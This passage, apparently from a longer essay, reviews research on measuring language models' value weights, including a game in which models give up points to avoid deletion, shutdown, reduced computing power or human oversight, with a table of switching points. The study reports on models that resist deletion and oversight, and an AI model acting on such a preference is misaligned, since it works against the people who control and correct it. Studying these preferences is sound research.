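The answers a model gives after reasoning may not reflect its true values. While reasoning, it may recall the principle that all lives count equally and apply it, which could reflect a firm commitment or just an awareness of how the answer will look. The life-stories study and the later kidney study also found that reasoning doesn't reliably bring models closer to people. To predict a model's cuts, a researcher should therefore measure its weights with the same reasoning setting the manager will use.

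### Giving up points to avoid deletion

If a weight reflects something a model cares about, the model should give up more to avoid a larger loss. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested this with consequences for the models themselves. In its game, a model is told to maximise its points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers ran each level 50 times for eight models, giving 48 pairs of model and consequence.

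They fitted a logit model to the share of answers that chose 3:

log-odds of choosing 3 = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × level

The model is equally likely to take or give up the third point when the level is −*β*₀/*β*₁. The table gives this switching point for some of the newer models and GPT-4o.

| Model | Less computing power | Deletion | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | Above 10 | 4.1 | No clear effect |
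| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No clear effect | 0.5 | No clear effect |

Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the point to avoid any level of deletion above zero but ignored a loss of computing power. Sonnet 4.5 accepted deletion up to level 4 and avoided it from level 5. Comparisons between penalties mean little, because level 3 of one may not be as bad as level 3 of another.

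The level had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 pairs. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five pairs as coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off in 26. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

That conclusion is probably too strong. To count as coherent, a model's share of 3s had to move in the same direction at every step, or not move at all. With 50 answers per level, the standard error of each share can reach seven percentage points, so a gradual decline will often include a small rise. GPT-4o's choices changed by 90 percentage points as restrictions on its capabilities increased, yet this counted as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't steady. An abrupt switch from always choosing 3 to never choosing it passes more easily. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also account for 12 of the 26 pairs with no trade-off.

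A model that always picks 3 may be following the prompt. It may weight the user's goal so heavily that no penalty on the scale outweighs it, just as a chooser who values the ramp highly enough will keep it at every price tested. A model that ignores the penalty altogether would also always pick 3, so the game can't distinguish the two.

A model that avoids deletion could be valuing its own survival, repeating a theme from stories about AI, or trying to stay in the game to score more points. To test the last explanation, the researchers told the models that this was the final round, so a model avoiding deletion only to score more points later should have stopped avoiding it. They report "paradoxical patterns" that don't fit pure point-seeking, although this version of the test had only 10 answers per level.

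### How training sets the weights

*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models' utilities resembled each other more than smaller models' did, and suggests that overlapping training text is the cause. That is plausible, but developers also use similar methods to turn text predictors into assistants, which could make the models' preferences more alike. Comparing a model's value weights before and after each stage of training would help separate the two causes.

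Two experiments show that later training can change the weights a great deal. In the first, *Utility Engineering* tried to give Llama 3.1 8B the preferences of a citizens' assembly. It used a larger Llama model to simulate six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from American census data, and trained the smaller model to match their votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of training.

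The new weights carried over to questions the model hadn't been trained on, so it learned more than a list of answers. But the citizens were simulated, and they may have differed from real Americans in ways the researchers couldn't see. If a city wanted a model to cut its budget the way its residents would, the city would need votes from the residents themselves.

The second experiment, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set a single weight precisely. Its researchers described the value of a portfolio as:

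*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

Here *μ* is the average return, *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures risk, and *β* is the model's aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The second portfolio's average return is 0.07 higher and its term in brackets is 0.0419 higher, so a model prefers it only if *β* is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67.

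All 12 models were averse to risk, but by different amounts, so the same question could lead to a different portfolio depending on whose model is asked. The researchers then trained an open model towards several chosen values of *β*, and its choices matched those targets closely. A developer could in principle train the weight on access or safety in the same way. If so, the weights in today's models depend partly on decisions that developers made or neglected to make, and a new version of a model could have different weights.

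### From weights to conduct

*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence that weights predict what models do beyond choices between two options. It asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared each reply with the model's utilities for the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

This shows that two ways of asking give similar answers. But the choices were hypothetical, and a model that named the most famous painting in both formats would also score well. After the citizens' assembly training, Llama's score on this test fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so its open answers matched its new utilities slightly less often than they had matched the old ones.

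A stricter test checks whether weights measured elsewhere predict a model's choices when those choices affect the outcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used this test on three fairly small open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models first answered 15 economic choice tests, including some where they divided a budget. They then played three games with a scripted partner, in which they could contribute to a shared fund, help prevent a collective loss, or draw on a resource that might run out.

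The researchers assumed that a model values an outcome as follows:

*U* = *m*[(1 − *s*) × own earnings + *s* × partner's earnings] − *q* × earnings gap + *e* × environmental benefit

Suppose each token a player contributes to the shared fund returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token then costs the player 0.6. If only earnings matter, and the player gives weight *s* to the partner's earnings and 1 − *s* to its own, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8*s* is more than 0.6(1 − *s*), which means *s* is above about 0.43. A model that keeps its tokens therefore seems to care more about itself than about its partner.

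But the model may have kept them for other reasons, such as failing to think beyond the current round or repeating its last move. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated those tendencies together with the preferences. They also allowed for lapses, in which the model picks at random, much as the life-stories study did.

The same idea would help with cuts. Suppose a language model picks a package with the ramp over one without it in 90% of repeats. Fitting an ordinary logit model to these choices would suggest a moderate preference. But the language model could also get to 90% with a very firm preference if it answered at random 20% of the time, since half of those random answers would include the ramp. Raising the ramp's price would help tell the two apart. If the preference is moderate, the share of choices with the ramp should fall gradually. If it is firm but with lapses, the share should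 stay near 90% until the ramp becomes too expensive and then fall sharply.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, the choice tests and the games gave quite different weights. In the tests, all three models weighted their partner's earnings roughly as much as their own. In the games, *s* was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also lower. The gap remained in the final round, when planning ahead no longer mattered. Every model earned more for itself in every game than its test answers predicted.

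Weights from one game predicted behaviour in the others much better. The researchers gave the models 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and compared two ways of predicting their choices. One used weights and decision habits estimated from a different game, while the other assumed that the models would follow their assigned priorities perfectly. In most comparisons, the estimates predicted the exact choice at least as well, without using the instructions.

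Observed choices can still be a poor guide to motives when two motives lead to the same action. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the loss-prevention game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. In the shared-resource game, taking less can raise a player's own earnings as well as protect the resource, which may make concern for the environment harder to detect. The models may also have followed the instruction less closely in that game.

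Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so nobody knows how much of the gap between tests and games comes from wording. A game's description may encourage a model to play to win, for example. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't fully separate preferences from mistakes, because different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

The safest approach for a manager is probably to estimate weights from tasks that closely resemble the real one. A researcher could fit the weights to a model's cuts on half of the available lists, then use them to predict its cuts on the other half. A harder test would be to give the model the centre's actual accounts and have it draft the orders. If the weights predicted those orders no better than a rule such as "drop the most expensive item", the manager would have little reason to rely on them.
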